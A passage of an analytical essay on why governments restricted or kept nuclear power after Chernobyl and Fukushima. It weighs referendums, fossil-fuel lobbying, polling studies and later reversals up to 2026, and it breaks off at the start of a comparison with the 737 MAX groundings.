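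The same division of power that kept supporters of nuclear power from getting the reactors running also helped prevent a formal phase-out, because opponents could not get the cabinet to adopt one. In Germany, by contrast, the federal parties came to agree on closing the reactors and wrote it into law.

### Italy's referendum

Italy closed all four of its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987. By 2011 Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to build new ones, and its opponents had collected enough signatures for a referendum to repeal the law that allowed this. The Constitutional Court approved their request in January 2011, two months before Fukushima, so the accident did not cause the referendum.

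That spring the government suspended its nuclear plans to try to avoid the vote, but Italy's highest court of appeal ruled that the vote should go ahead. On 12 and 13 June about 55% of eligible voters took part, and about 94% of them voted against the plans.

Turnout mattered more than the margin because an Italian referendum of this kind is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes, and none had met this requirement since 1995. People who wanted new reactors therefore had a good reason to stay at home, so the 94% greatly overstates how united Italians were. About half of the electorate voted against the plans.

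Fukushima probably helped the referendum reach the required turnout. But Italians were also voting on privatizing water services and on a law that let Berlusconi avoid appearing at his trials. Turnout was almost the same for all the questions, so nobody can tell from the result how many people came because of nuclear power.

Italy's decision also cost less than Germany's because Italy had no working reactors to close. No plant workers would lose their jobs, and the companies that hoped to build reactors had not yet started.

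### Sweden after two accidents

Nohrstedt concluded that Sweden would not have held its referendum on nuclear power without the Three Mile Island accident, and saw short-term political interests behind it. A general election was due in September 1979, less than six months after the accident. The Liberal government called the referendum with the support of the Social Democrats, and holding it in March 1980 kept the issue largely out of the election campaign.

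All three options on the ballot would have ended nuclear power eventually. The strictest option got 38.7% of the vote and would have closed the six working reactors within ten years and added no more. The other two, which got 39.1% and 18.9%, would have let Sweden complete its program of twelve reactors before closing them gradually. Parliament afterwards set 2010 as the deadline.

A majority of Swedish voters chose a phase-out that began by doubling the number of reactors. Csereklyei points out that the government's decisions to let companies load fuel into new reactors and build more of them made people doubt how serious the phase-out was. The phase-out was binding on paper, but its costs were thirty years away.

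Chernobyl spread fallout over parts of Sweden, and public pressure was immense, according to Csereklyei, but the governing party did not speed up the phase-out. Sweden had held an election seven months earlier, and the next was more than two years away. The two Swedish decisions are consistent with the idea that politicians respond more when an election is close. But by the time of Chernobyl, Sweden also had a date for closing its reactors, so the government could answer its critics by pointing to existing policy, which it could not have done in 1979.

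### Would the outcomes have been different?

The election in Baden-Württemberg probably affected how quickly Germany decided to phase out nuclear power more than whether it did. Without the election, Merkel might have waited for the safety review before shutting any reactors. A phase-out of some kind still seems likely, because her coalition passed the law after losing that election and almost all the opposition wanted one too.

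The strength of Germany's anti-nuclear movement is a more plausible explanation. Rinscheid argues that Germany would not have changed course without its long-established anti-nuclear coalition, and that a determined leader could not have made up for its absence. Kan's failure in Japan supports this. But Japan also had three large manufacturers of nuclear plants (Hitachi, Mitsubishi and Toshiba) and fewer good substitutes for nuclear power, and Kan's own party was about to abandon him. Any of these could have defeated him even if the Japanese movement had been stronger.

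Germany probably did not need a renewables industry to commit to closing its reactors eventually, because the first phase-out became law in 2002, when renewables supplied less than a tenth of the country's electricity. More plausibly, Merkel needed renewables, spare capacity and connections to neighboring grids to shut eight reactors almost overnight.

Skea and colleagues rated Germany, Japan and Britain on ten features to compare such factors more systematically. They rated the anti-nuclear movement as strong in Germany, medium in Britain and weak in Japan. Those ratings do not match the outcomes, because Japan's government announced a phase-out and Britain's did not. They attributed Britain's decision mainly to lower anxiety about nuclear risks and greater trust in regulators. This explanation may be right, but Skea and colleagues rated only three countries, did so after the event, and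 describe their ratings as subjective.

Britain is also a useful test of explanations based on anti-nuclear parties. The Liberal Democrats opposed nuclear power in the 2010 election and were in government when the accident happened, but they kept to their coalition agreement and supported new reactors. An anti-nuclear party in the cabinet doesn't help opponents of nuclear power much if it has already conceded the issue in a coalition deal.

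Local consent fairly clearly made a difference in Japan in 2011 and 2012, when the national government wanted to restart reactors and local leaders stopped it. Its effect in later years is less certain, because most plants would have had to wait for the new regulator to review them even if every governor had agreed. The courts' effect is easiest to see at Takahama, where the reactors had already passed that review.

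Italy would have held the referendum even without the accident, though perhaps with too few voters for the result to be valid. Even if the government had won, it might never have built any reactors, because it would still have needed investors to pay for them. Sweden's parties were already divided over nuclear power, so the country might well have restricted it eventually without Three Mile Island, but probably not through a referendum in 1980.

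Nobody can rerun any of these decisions with one factor removed, and the German case shows how little we can learn from one country's facts about why it acted. Schneider sorts the published explanations of the phase-out into eight types, most of them at least plausible. A politician might close reactors before an election because she has changed her mind or because she fears losing votes. Merkel's statements can't show which applied to her, because she had good reason to give the same explanation either way. A better test would compare many politicians who saw the same accident but faced different voters.

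## Evidence on individual politicians and voters

Comparing members of one legislature avoids much of the difficulty of comparing countries, because the members all work under the same constitution and election calendar. Hundreds of members of the US Congress learned about Chernobyl in the same week, and Congress kept voting on nuclear power bills for years afterwards. Some members received campaign money from coal, oil and gas companies, which compete with nuclear power, while others received little or none.

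### Donations and votes in Congress

Makarin and colleagues matched fossil-fuel companies' donations with 37,203 votes by individual members on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. They classified each bill by whether it would help or hurt the nuclear industry, and counted a vote for a harmful bill or against a helpful one as anti-nuclear. Many of the anti-nuclear votes may therefore have been against helping the industry, rather than for restricting it.

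Makarin and colleagues compare each member's votes across two-year election cycles. They test whether a member voted against nuclear power more often in cycles when she received more fossil-fuel money, after allowing for how members in general voted on each bill. They also test whether this relationship changed after Chernobyl. A senator who had always disliked reactors, and had always received coal companies' money for that reason, would not affect the result.

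In the table below, a positive number means that members were more likely to act that way when they had more fossil-fuel money.

| What the member did | Before Chernobyl | After Chernobyl | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted pro-nuclear | +0.050 | −0.083 | −0.134 |
| Voted anti-nuclear | −0.139 | +0.084 | +0.223 |
| Was absent | +0.090 | −0.002 | −0.092 |

The main text of the draft doesn't give the unit for donations, so the numbers are better evidence of the direction of the relationship than of its size. Before the accident, members with more fossil-fuel money voted against nuclear power less often than members with less, and afterward they did so slightly more often. The disappearance of the earlier pattern accounts for about three-fifths of the 0.223 change.

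Makarin and colleagues think that fear made donations more effective. In their account, many members supported nuclear power so firmly before the accident that a donation could at most persuade them to miss a vote, but afterwards the same members were willing to consider voting no. Fear could instead have made donations pointless, if voters had already turned members against reactors. The evidence from absences is rather weak, though, because absences fell throughout Congress, from 12% of the records to 4%, which left less room for donations to affect them.

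Voting on nuclear power in Congress as a whole hardly changed after Chernobyl. Of the votes members cast, 40% were pro-nuclear before the accident and 42% were afterwards. This comparison is rough because the bills were different, but the accident seems to have changed who opposed nuclear power more than how many did.

A company that wants to influence policy should care most about close votes. The coefficients in Makarin and colleagues' draft add up to a link of about 0.26 between donations and anti-nuclear votes after Chernobyl on bills that 40–60% of voters supported, and only about 0.02 on other bills. They also picked out 37 high-stakes bills, which directly affected the building of reactors or investment in them. On these, the link went from about −0.53 before the accident to +0.10 after it.

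### What the donations leave open

The −0.53 is odd because it means that fossil-fuel money used to be associated with strong support for nuclear power on the most important bills. Makarin and colleagues suggest that companies gave money to the members they most needed to win over. That is plausible, but it implies that companies chose recipients partly by how they expected them to vote.

If companies chose recipients this way before Chernobyl, they could afterwards have stopped courting supporters of nuclear power and started rewarding members who had just turned against it. The table would then look the same even if no donation had changed a vote. Comparing each member with herself over time doesn't solve this problem, because the member's own opinion has changed.

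Constituents' interests are another possible explanation. A member from a coal district might want to protect local jobs, and Chernobyl gave him a respectable reason to vote against reactors. Coal companies might then have donated more to him, but he would have been voting to protect jobs in his district.

The timing suggests that the accident mattered. Makarin and colleagues estimated the relationship separately for each election cycle and found no trend before Chernobyl, a strong link with anti-nuclear votes right after it, and a weaker one in later years. But this pattern would appear whether companies donated to buy votes or to reward allies. Studying donations that companies made for unrelated reasons, such as a pending tax bill, would better distinguish between the two.

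The 381 fossil-fuel companies in the data also seem to have increased their donations relative to other corporate donors, by an estimated 41% in the 1986 cycle and 49% over the following decade. Neither estimate is very precise, and because about 80% of the observations are zeros, the percentages are as hard to interpret as Csereklyei's for reactor construction. More companies started donating, but existing donors did not clearly give more.

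After Fukushima, donations from the fossil-fuel industry rose by an estimated 145%. The shale boom was making oil and gas companies richer at the time, so the accident may not be the main reason. The United States went no further than safety upgrades, so even a large increase in spending by nuclear power's rivals is not enough to stop a country from building reactors.

### Newspapers and coal miners

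Fossil-fuel companies could also have influenced what people read. Makarin and colleagues collected the three largest daily newspapers in each US state for the six months before and after Chernobyl, and used ChatGPT to identify advertisements and to judge whether articles were for or against nuclear power. The companies did not advertise more after the accident. But newspapers that had already depended more on their advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. If one newspaper had twice another's share of fossil-fuel advertising, its anti-nuclear coverage increased by about 17% more. (The draft's figure of over 20% comes from treating a doubling as if it were a small change.)

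Editors may have been trying to please their advertisers. However, a newspaper with many oil company advertisements is probably published where many people work for oil companies, and its readers may have been more interested in the dangers of a competing industry. The two groups of newspapers had similar trends before the accident, but that doesn't show that they would have reacted to it the same way without the advertising.

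In Britain, miners' unions, whose industry competed with nuclear power, publicly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament (MPs). The unions had just lost a long strike against Margaret Thatcher's government, which saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so Makarin and colleagues counted speeches from 1983 to 1989. The average MP gave one anti-nuclear speech every four years. After Chernobyl, union-sponsored MPs gave about one and a half more a year, relative to other MPs.

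These MPs didn't talk more about hospitals, health, clean water or clean air, so they had not become more worried about public safety in general. Labour MPs backed by other unions did not change. The British evidence is more convincing than the American because the researchers could check the most obvious alternative explanations.

Pit closures are a more serious alternative explanation. Between the end of 1985 and 1990, the number of British coal mines fell from 133 to 65, and the number of miners from 114,000 to 49,000. The miners' MPs would have had increasing reason to attack nuclear power, coal's competitor, even without Chernobyl. Of the anti-nuclear speeches in the data, 43% mentioned coal and only 10% mentioned Chernobyl.

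The gap between the miners' MPs and the rest appeared in 1987, not in the first months after the accident. It opened mainly in the run-up to that year's general election and then lasted. British newspapers had covered Chernobyl heavily for only about 30 days, so a rival industry may matter most after the public has lost interest. Olson's theory suggests that the nuclear industry should try to postpone decisions until then, but coal companies and miners' unions stay interested because they still compete with nuclear power.

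So a substitute's producers could turn fear into policy in two steps. The accident makes it easier for a politician to oppose the technology, and the producers then give some politicians a lasting reason to do so. This would also explain why, as Qian reported, reactor growth slowed more in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on an economics blog, calls such lobbying "just how democracy works". Whether the lobbying succeeds matters much more to a forecaster than whether it is legitimate. It did not succeed in Britain, where the miners' MPs were in opposition and the government made no major change to nuclear policy after Chernobyl.

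### Why opinion fell more in some countries

Politicians can use public fear only where it exists, and it varied widely between countries after the Fukushima accident. Between 21 March and 10 April 2011, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries whether they favored nuclear power and whether they had favored it before the earthquake. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) reports that support fell from 51% to 46.5% in the 41 countries outside Japan with usable data. It fell by 19 percentage points in Iraq and by 1 point in Colombia, and stayed the same in Spain.

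Three groups of researchers have tried to explain these differences. Kim, Kim and Kim (2013) used this poll in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*. Latré and colleagues reanalyzed the same poll with a different statistical model. In *The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions about Nuclear Power around the Globe*, Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018) instead used polls actually taken before and after the accident, in 28 countries. The table shows how little their results agree.

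| Feature of the country | Gallup poll, 2013 analysis | Gallup poll, 2017 reanalysis | Polls from before and after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Fukushima | Larger fall farther away | Larger fall nearby | No clear effect |
| Nuclear power at home | Smaller fall where its share of electricity was higher | No clear effect | Smaller fall in countries with reactors, but the share made no clear difference |
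| Control of the press | Larger fall where the press was less free | No clear effect | Smaller fall where the press was less free |
| Reactors under construction | Not tested | Larger fall | Not tested |

Analyses of the same poll have found both that distance from Fukushima made people more worried and that it made them less worried. The conflict may come from how the analyses treated the sample. The poll covered over 23,000 people in 41 countries, but everyone in Finland, for example, lives about equally far from Fukushima, so for a question about distance the sample size is closer to 41 than to 23,000. An analysis that ignores this will often mistake chance patterns for real ones. Latré and colleagues used a multilevel model, which takes it into account, but they could not tell whether Kim and colleagues had also accounted for it.

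The studies also covered different countries. Latré and colleagues left out Morocco, where support supposedly rose by 20 points, and included Germany, while Kim and colleagues did the opposite. With so few countries, one or two can change the result. In Latré and colleagues' analysis, the effect of distance disappeared when they excluded China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam, and the effect of reactors under construction disappeared when they excluded China and Russia. People in those countries may have reacted strongly because they lived near Japan, because their governments were planning or building reactors, or for some other reason, and the poll can't separate these explanations.

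National circumstances predicted the level of support for nuclear power. People in countries with reactors viewed it more favorably both before and after the accident. But Latré and colleagues conclude that national circumstances were weak predictors of how far support would fall.

Bauer and colleagues argue that people far from a nuclear accident interpret it through what their society remembers about nuclear power, and that earlier research focused on the wrong factors. As evidence, they compare how much opinion of nuclear power fell after Chernobyl and after Fukushima in 11 countries, and find a correlation of 0.84 (the maximum is 1). Italians reacted most strongly to both accidents.

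This is the best predictor of opinion in any of the three studies, but the sample is only 11 countries. With so few, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.96, by a standard calculation. It also isn't clear that memory is the cause. A country with a strong anti-nuclear movement in both 1986 and 2011 would probably react strongly both times, whatever people remembered. And reactions to Three Mile Island were almost unrelated to reactions to Chernobyl only seven years later (a correlation of 0.08), although people should have remembered the earlier accident well.

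Another of their measures of memory, the growth in support for nuclear power between 1996 and 2010, gives even less stable results. They expected the reaction to Fukushima to depend on this growth. Across 31 countries, growing support was associated with a slightly smaller fall in support after the accident, but across a subset of 23 countries it was associated with a much larger fall.

Bauer and colleagues also criticize the Gallup poll because people who have just watched reactors explode on television may exaggerate how much they used to like nuclear power. Latré and colleagues share this concern because the interviewers mentioned the accident before asking about earlier opinions. The averages don't obviously support it, though, since Bauer and colleagues' own polls show a fall of about 10 points, compared with 4.5 in the Gallup data. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because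 Bauer and colleagues' score leaves out people with no opinion and covers different countries, but they don't suggest that the recalled changes were much too large.

### What Merkel's party gained by changing course

Even where support for nuclear power fell sharply, politicians still needed to expect some benefit from following public opinion. Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, estimated this benefit for Merkel's CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. They used a series of online surveys, each of about 1,000 Germans, who rated their own and the parties' positions on nuclear power from −5 (close all plants immediately) to +5 (build more).

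The average German's position on nuclear power had already moved from 0.0 in spring 2009 to −1.0 in mid-2010, and was −2.2 just after the accident. Supporters of the governing CDU/CSU moved much more, from +1.5 to −1.3. Supporters of the Greens changed little because they already opposed nuclear power about as strongly as the scale allowed. The accident was therefore most dangerous for the CDU/CSU, whose supporters suddenly disagreed with its policy.

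The German government's reversal on nuclear power did not attract other parties' voters, because few of them believed it. In May 2011, 72% of Germans thought the reversal was not credible. About 60% of CDU/CSU supporters believed it, but only about 12% of opposition supporters did. Meyer and Schoen attribute this gap to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept claims that suit one's loyalties.

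To find out how much support the reversal had saved the CDU/CSU, Meyer and Schoen estimated how the distance between a voter's and a party's positions on nuclear power affected voting intentions, holding party loyalty and general ideology constant. They then recalculated voting intentions as if voters still perceived the parties' positions as they had in 2010. In this simulation, 9–14% of the CDU/CSU's core supporters would have left. The Greens would have gained the most, winning over about 4% of CDU/CSU supporters. The CDU/CSU's total loss would have been about 1–2% of all voting intentions.

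Such a small loss can still decide a close election. The true loss might have been larger, because if the government had stood by its policy, the opposition would have campaigned on nuclear power and made it matter more to voters. But people change their voting intentions more easily than their votes.

The simulation also takes the change in supporters' opinions as given, but Merkel may have caused some of it. The survey only began asking about nuclear power on 14 March, the day she suspended the lifetime extension. As Meyer and Schoen acknowledge, people sometimes adopt the views of politicians they like. If many CDU/CSU supporters turned against nuclear power because Merkel did, she would have lost fewer of them by defending it. The March survey also included only 92 CDU/CSU supporters.

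Meyer and Schoen's results suggest that a vote-seeking government should reverse its policy only when its own voters have turned against the policy and have another party to vote for. It has little to gain from its opponents' voters. German conservatives who had turned against nuclear power could vote for the Greens or the Social Democrats, although Meyer and Schoen don't claim to know what Merkel was thinking. In a country where every large party supports the technology, a government could ignore the same change of opinion at much less risk.

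### Large shifts without restrictions

Public opinion doesn't seem to drive policy directly. If it did, the countries where support for nuclear power fell furthest would have been the most likely to restrict it. Germany and Italy fit this pattern, but many other countries don't.

In the Gallup poll, support fell by 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea, roughly three times the international average, yet both countries later built more reactors. Latré and colleagues also list Russia as a country where support fell sharply but policy stayed the same.

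Democratic governments can also ignore their citizens like this. South Korea was a democracy by then, and so were Hungary and Romania. Bauer and colleagues group Hungary and Romania with Bulgaria and Lithuania. In that group, acceptance fell by 42 points on average, one of the largest falls in their data, yet Hungary and Romania continued with their plans for new reactors. Germany is in a group with Denmark, France and the United States, where acceptance fell by about 22 points on average. Germany closed eight reactors within months, while France and the United States closed none in response. Group averages can hide large differences between countries, but there is no sign in these averages that the size of the fall decided the policy.

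After Chernobyl, too, the share of Finns with a positive opinion of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22%, according to OECD figures that Makarin and colleagues cite, yet Cornelisse coded Finland as making no major change. Conversely, acceptance in Belgium fell by only 8 points after Fukushima, and Belgium kept its phase-out law.

The level of public support after an accident may predict restrictions better than the change in support does. Before Fukushima, 84% of Chinese and 87% of South Korean respondents favored nuclear power, so even after a large fall most still favored it. Most Germans had opposed longer reactor lifetimes before the accident. But the level isn't a reliable predictor either, since governments in Spain, Finland and Japan supported nuclear power against majority opinion.

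Governments also have to decide before they know how long a change of opinion will last. Merkel suspended the lifetime extension a week before the Gallup interviews began, so she was reacting to what she expected voters to think. Latré and colleagues note that opinion usually stabilizes some time after a nuclear accident. Public pressure may therefore fade before a government acts, or a law passed quickly may outlast the fear that prompted it.

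Opinion among the governing party's supporters might predict restriction better than the national average does. In Germany, these supporters' views shifted more than twice as much as those of the public as a whole. None of the three international comparisons separates voters by party, so it is unknown whether this was unusual.

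## Which restrictions lasted

Later governments, which face different voters and fuel prices, may repeal a restriction passed soon after an accident. In the fifteen years since Fukushima, politicians or voters have challenged most of the restrictions that followed it. The table below compares policy two years after the accident with policy in December 2026.

| Country | Policy in March 2013 | Policy in December 2026 | Working reactors before the accident | Working reactors now |
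|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | All reactors to close by the end of 2022 | Phase-out complete and still law | 17 | 0 |
| Belgium | Phase-out by 2025 | Phase-out law repealed; two reactors to run until at least 2035 | 7 | 2 |
| Switzerland | Planned replacements cancelled | Parliament has voted to lift the ban on new plants; public vote likely in 2027 | 5 | 4 |
| Taiwan | All reactors to close at 40 years | Voters have rejected the phase-out; restart of one plant in preparation | 6 | 0 |
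| Italy | Return to nuclear power rejected by referendum | Law passed to prepare for new reactors | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | Nearly all reactors offline, stricter rules in preparation | Restarts one by one; government wants new reactors | 54 | 15 restarted |
| Sweden | Replacement reactors allowed | New reactors allowed | 10 | 6 |

Laws restricting nuclear power are a poor guide to how many reactors close. Switzerland restricted nuclear power after Fukushima, but only one of its reactors has closed since, compared with four in Sweden, which did not restrict it. The owners closed all five, mostly for economic reasons. Belgium repealed its phase-out law, but five of its seven reactors closed anyway, two of them after the repeal.

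### New laws, few new reactors

In September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval to a law on returning to nuclear power, by 81 votes to 51, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, but doesn't authorize any reactors. The government wants small modular reactors, but industry estimates put the price of a single 300-megawatt unit at €3–6 billion, or €10,000–20,000 per kilowatt. Michele Governatori, an adviser at the think tank ECCO, expects the new rules to show that private investors have little interest.

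Switzerland's ban on new plants took effect only in 2018, and the proposal to close existing reactors at 50 years never became law. Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban. The Greens, Social Democrats and Green Liberals then collected more than 131,800 signatures for a referendum, which required 50,000, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). Voters could decide in February 2027 at the earliest. Because the ban is now the status quo, the right to force a referendum helps opponents of nuclear power preserve the ban, as Tsebelis's theory would predict.

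Taiwan's reactors closed by default even after voters had rejected the phase-out. The Democratic Progressive Party won power in 2016 and passed a law requiring Taiwan to be nuclear-free by 2025. Voters abolished that provision in a 2018 referendum, but the reactors' licenses still expired after 40 years and the government refused to extend them. In May 2025 the opposition majority in the legislature allowed extensions to 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The last reactor shut down days later.

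On 28 November 2026, 62% of Taiwanese voters supported abandoning the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. The result doesn't require the government to restart any reactors. The cabinet says it would first need assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus, according to ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026). The last condition is vague enough that the cabinet could use it to justify a long delay.

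Japan has restarted 15 reactors since 2011, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). The latest is at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata, the prefecture whose governor once refused to approve restarts. Power Technology's *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026) reports that nuclear output reached 101 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is a little over a third of the 2010 level. The safety rules still cause delays. Another reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa will start more than a year late because its owner is behind schedule on an anti-terrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

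### How a distant closing date left time for repeal

Germany and Belgium both had phase-out laws, and green parties in government, when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and gas prices soared. Germany's last three reactors were due to close ten months later, while Belgium's two youngest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, had almost four years left.

The German government let its reactors run three and a half months longer, until April 2023. The Belgian government and the operator, Electrabel, started negotiating a ten-year extension. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that Electrabel submitted its safety studies in December 2024, then shut each reactor for an overhaul in 2025. The second reactor restarted that October, more than three and a half years after the invasion. By then a new coalition had taken office, and parliament had repealed the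 phase-out law by a large majority.

The two countries also differed in other ways. Germany, for example, had a stronger anti-nuclear movement, so its government might have closed the reactors even with more time. But Belgium's other reactors allow a comparison within one country. Doel 3 closed in September 2022 and Tihange 2 in January 2023, under the same government and during the gas crisis. Like the German reactors, both were near their scheduled closing dates. However, inspectors had found flaws in the steel of both reactor vessels years earlier, which made them less attractive to keep running.

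A later closing date gave Belgium the choice to keep its reactors, but Doel 1, Doel 2 and Tihange 1 still closed in 2025, at about 50 years old. Doel 2 and Tihange 1 closed after Belgium had repealed its phase-out law, because they had not completed the safety studies and overhauls that old reactors need.

The further away a phase-out's deadline is, the more likely the law is to be repealed first, even if the risk in any single year is low. If there is a 5% chance each year that a government repeals the law, a phase-out due in two years has a 90% chance of surviving until its deadline, compared with 57% for one due in eleven years and 21% for one due in thirty. Germany's 2011 law survived its eleven years, but Sweden's thirty-year deadline did not hold. In 2010, when the deadline arrived, ten of Sweden's twelve reactors were still running and parliament allowed companies to replace them.

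### Dismantled or only switched off

A reactor closure is easier to reverse if the reactor still exists. Japan kept most of its reactors intact and could restart some after more than a decade. Maanshan, the last Taiwanese plant to close, could run again as soon as 2028, according to the economy minister quoted in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The ministry considers restarts feasible at two of Taiwan's three plants, but not at Chinshan, which closed first.

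In Germany, people disagree about how much nuclear capacity is left to restart. In June 2026, a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the government that reactivation was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The managers have spent their careers in the industry, and a technically feasible restart could still be expensive. The German commentary *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft* discusses a study that promises a return within four years, but the commentary argues that reviving the old plants would cost more than it is worth. Some of the plants have been undergoing dismantling for years, so the cost of returning probably rises with each year of delay.

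Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called Germany's nuclear phase-out a mistake. His Christian Democrats formed a coalition in 2025 with the Social Democrats, who helped pass the original phase-out, and Germany has not reopened a reactor. The dismantling of old reactors can't fully explain this, because a government that wanted nuclear power could still allow new plants, as Italy's is trying to do. Italy closed its last reactors after the 1987 referendum, so it had no usable plants to restart when parliament changed the law.

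Dismantling reactors therefore protects a restriction's effect on electricity production much better than it protects the law. Dismantling is also partly a result of politics, because owners are more likely to start it when they expect no future government to want the reactors back.

### When the substitute became expensive

If restrictions depend on cheap substitutes, governments should reverse them when substitutes become expensive. The 2022 gas crisis was a good test because, like the accident, it affected many governments at once. Belgium responded by extending the operation of some reactors by ten years, and Italy's government cites energy-security problems exposed by the invasion of Ukraine as a reason for its new nuclear law. Germany delayed its last reactor closures only briefly, although it had relied heavily on Russian gas.

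Germany's nuclear phase-out contributed less to its factory closures than Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) implies. The article describes the country's bet on Russian gas as a disaster that closed factories. However, the three remaining reactors supplied only about 6% of German electricity in 2022, and most of the country's gas went to heating and industry. Keeping the reactors would have helped, but it could not have replaced the missing gas.

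Taiwan planned to phase out nuclear power and rely on imported liquefied natural gas for half of its electricity. By the end of August 2026, the state power company's gas costs were more than NT$70 billion (US$2.15 billion) above prewar levels, and business groups were demanding a faster nuclear restart (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*). Three months later, voters rejected the phase-out.

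This price rise is unlikely to have caused the change of policy, because Taiwanese voters had already turned against the phase-out provision in 2018 and the legislature had allowed longer licenses in 2025. The 2026 referendum was also held on the same day as local elections, which helps turnout. A pro-nuclear referendum in August 2025 had failed because too few people voted. The political scientist Wei-hao Huang told the Associated Press that he barely saw the issue in the campaign and that the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) wanted to use it to mobilize its own supporters.

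Keeping reactors open can also be expensive for the state, even when energy prices are high. Extending Doel 4 and Tihange 3 cost the Belgian state about €27 million in the first six months, according to BRF's *Verlängerte Laufzeit von Doel 4 und Tihange 3 kostet mehr als*. High energy prices seem to give politicians a reason to reconsider a phase-out, without determining what they decide.

### Whether its supporters stayed in office

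Belgium's parliament repealed the phase-out only after the greens had left the government. In Italy, a right-wing coalition under Giorgia Meloni passed the new law despite resistance from the opposition. Spain may soon provide another test, because its left-wing government planned to close the country's reactors but conservative parties won the election of 29 November 2026. Energy did not decide that election, according to Heatmap News, so a reversal would be a side effect of voters' other concerns.

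However, a restriction can weaken while its supporters are still in office. The Belgian greens helped negotiate the extension of two reactors. In Taiwan, the DPP has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986 and has held the presidency since 2016. Yet Global Taiwan Institute's *From "Nuclear-Free Homeland" to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026) describes how President Lai Ching-te has considered restarts since taking office in 2024. The opposition controls the legislature, so Lai may be adapting to its power or to public opinion without having changed his mind.

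Restrictions can also last under a government that opposes them. Japan's Liberal Democrats support nuclear power and have led the government since December 2012, but 39 of the 54 reactors have not restarted, and many of their owners have decided to close them permanently. Which party governs therefore helps predict changes in the law but is a poor guide to how many reactors will run.

### Companies that no longer want reactors

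Swiss power companies support lifting the ban, although their alliance stresses that this would not mean building a plant. Elsewhere, governments often want reactors more than companies do, even though the theory of industrial lobbying suggests that nuclear companies should lead the campaign for repeal.

The Belgian state is trying to buy all seven of the country's reactors from the French company Engie so that it can extend their operation and develop new ones. In November 2026 they still disagreed about the price and gave themselves until 12 December to reach a deal. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws to force a sale if the talks fail, according to *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Japan's government now allows new reactors, but *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen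 auf Zurückhaltung* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that power companies are hesitant to build them.

Restrictions may reinforce themselves. A company that expects to close its reactors invests elsewhere, and after a decade it has less reason to fight for nuclear power. High building costs probably explain part of the hesitation too, since they would make companies cautious even without a restriction. In Taiwan, the pressure for repeal came largely on behalf of electricity users. The KMT argued that the semiconductor and AI industries needed a stable power supply.

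### What a two-year study gets wrong

By March 2013, Germany, Belgium, Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy had restricted or rejected nuclear power. By December 2026, parliament or voters in four of the five had moved to undo the decision, and only Germany's restriction remained fully intact. The factors that seemed in 2013 to explain the restrictions may therefore explain only the early decisions, most of which did not last in law.

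Stopping early also misses restrictions that took effect later. In March 2013, neither Belgium nor Taiwan had permanently closed a reactor, and Switzerland had not yet passed its ban into law. Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan had a total of 35 working reactors before the accident and have six now. The restrictions did not cause all 29 closures, because some of those reactors would have closed from old age anyway.

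The date chosen for a comparison can reverse the ranking of two countries. Cornelisse coded Switzerland's response to Fukushima as a major change and Belgium's as no major change. Since then, five of Belgium's seven reactors have closed, compared with one of Switzerland's five, which its owner chose to close. Cornelisse's conditions, such as an adversarial debate and heavy media coverage, may help predict which governments announce a new policy. To predict how many reactors close, a researcher would also need to know when the licenses expire and who has to agree to extend them.

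## Tests from aircraft, vaccines and ozone-depleting chemicals

The factors that mattered after Chernobyl and Fukushima may not matter for other technologies, because nuclear power is unusual. Reactors take years to build, run for decades and frighten people more than most machines do. Three other cases help to test whether the same factors apply: an airliner model that crashed twice, a vaccine that caused rare blood clots, and a group of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In each case, many governments had similar evidence at about the same time but made different decisions.

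### The order in which countries grounded the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. No country grounded the model. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed, killing 157, and within three days nearly every country that used the aircraft had stopped flying it. The suspected cause was MCAS, software that can push the nose down when a sensor wrongly indicates that the aircraft is climbing too steeply.

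| Authority | Date in March 2019 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | Both aircraft were new and crashed during takeoff; "zero tolerance" for safety hazards |
| Ireland | 12 March | Too little information from the flight recorder |
| United Kingdom | 12 March | Similarity of the two accidents |
| European Union | 12 March, evening | Precaution |
| Canada | 13 March | Satellite data showing similar flight paths |
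| United States | 13 March, about two hours after Canada | Evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data |

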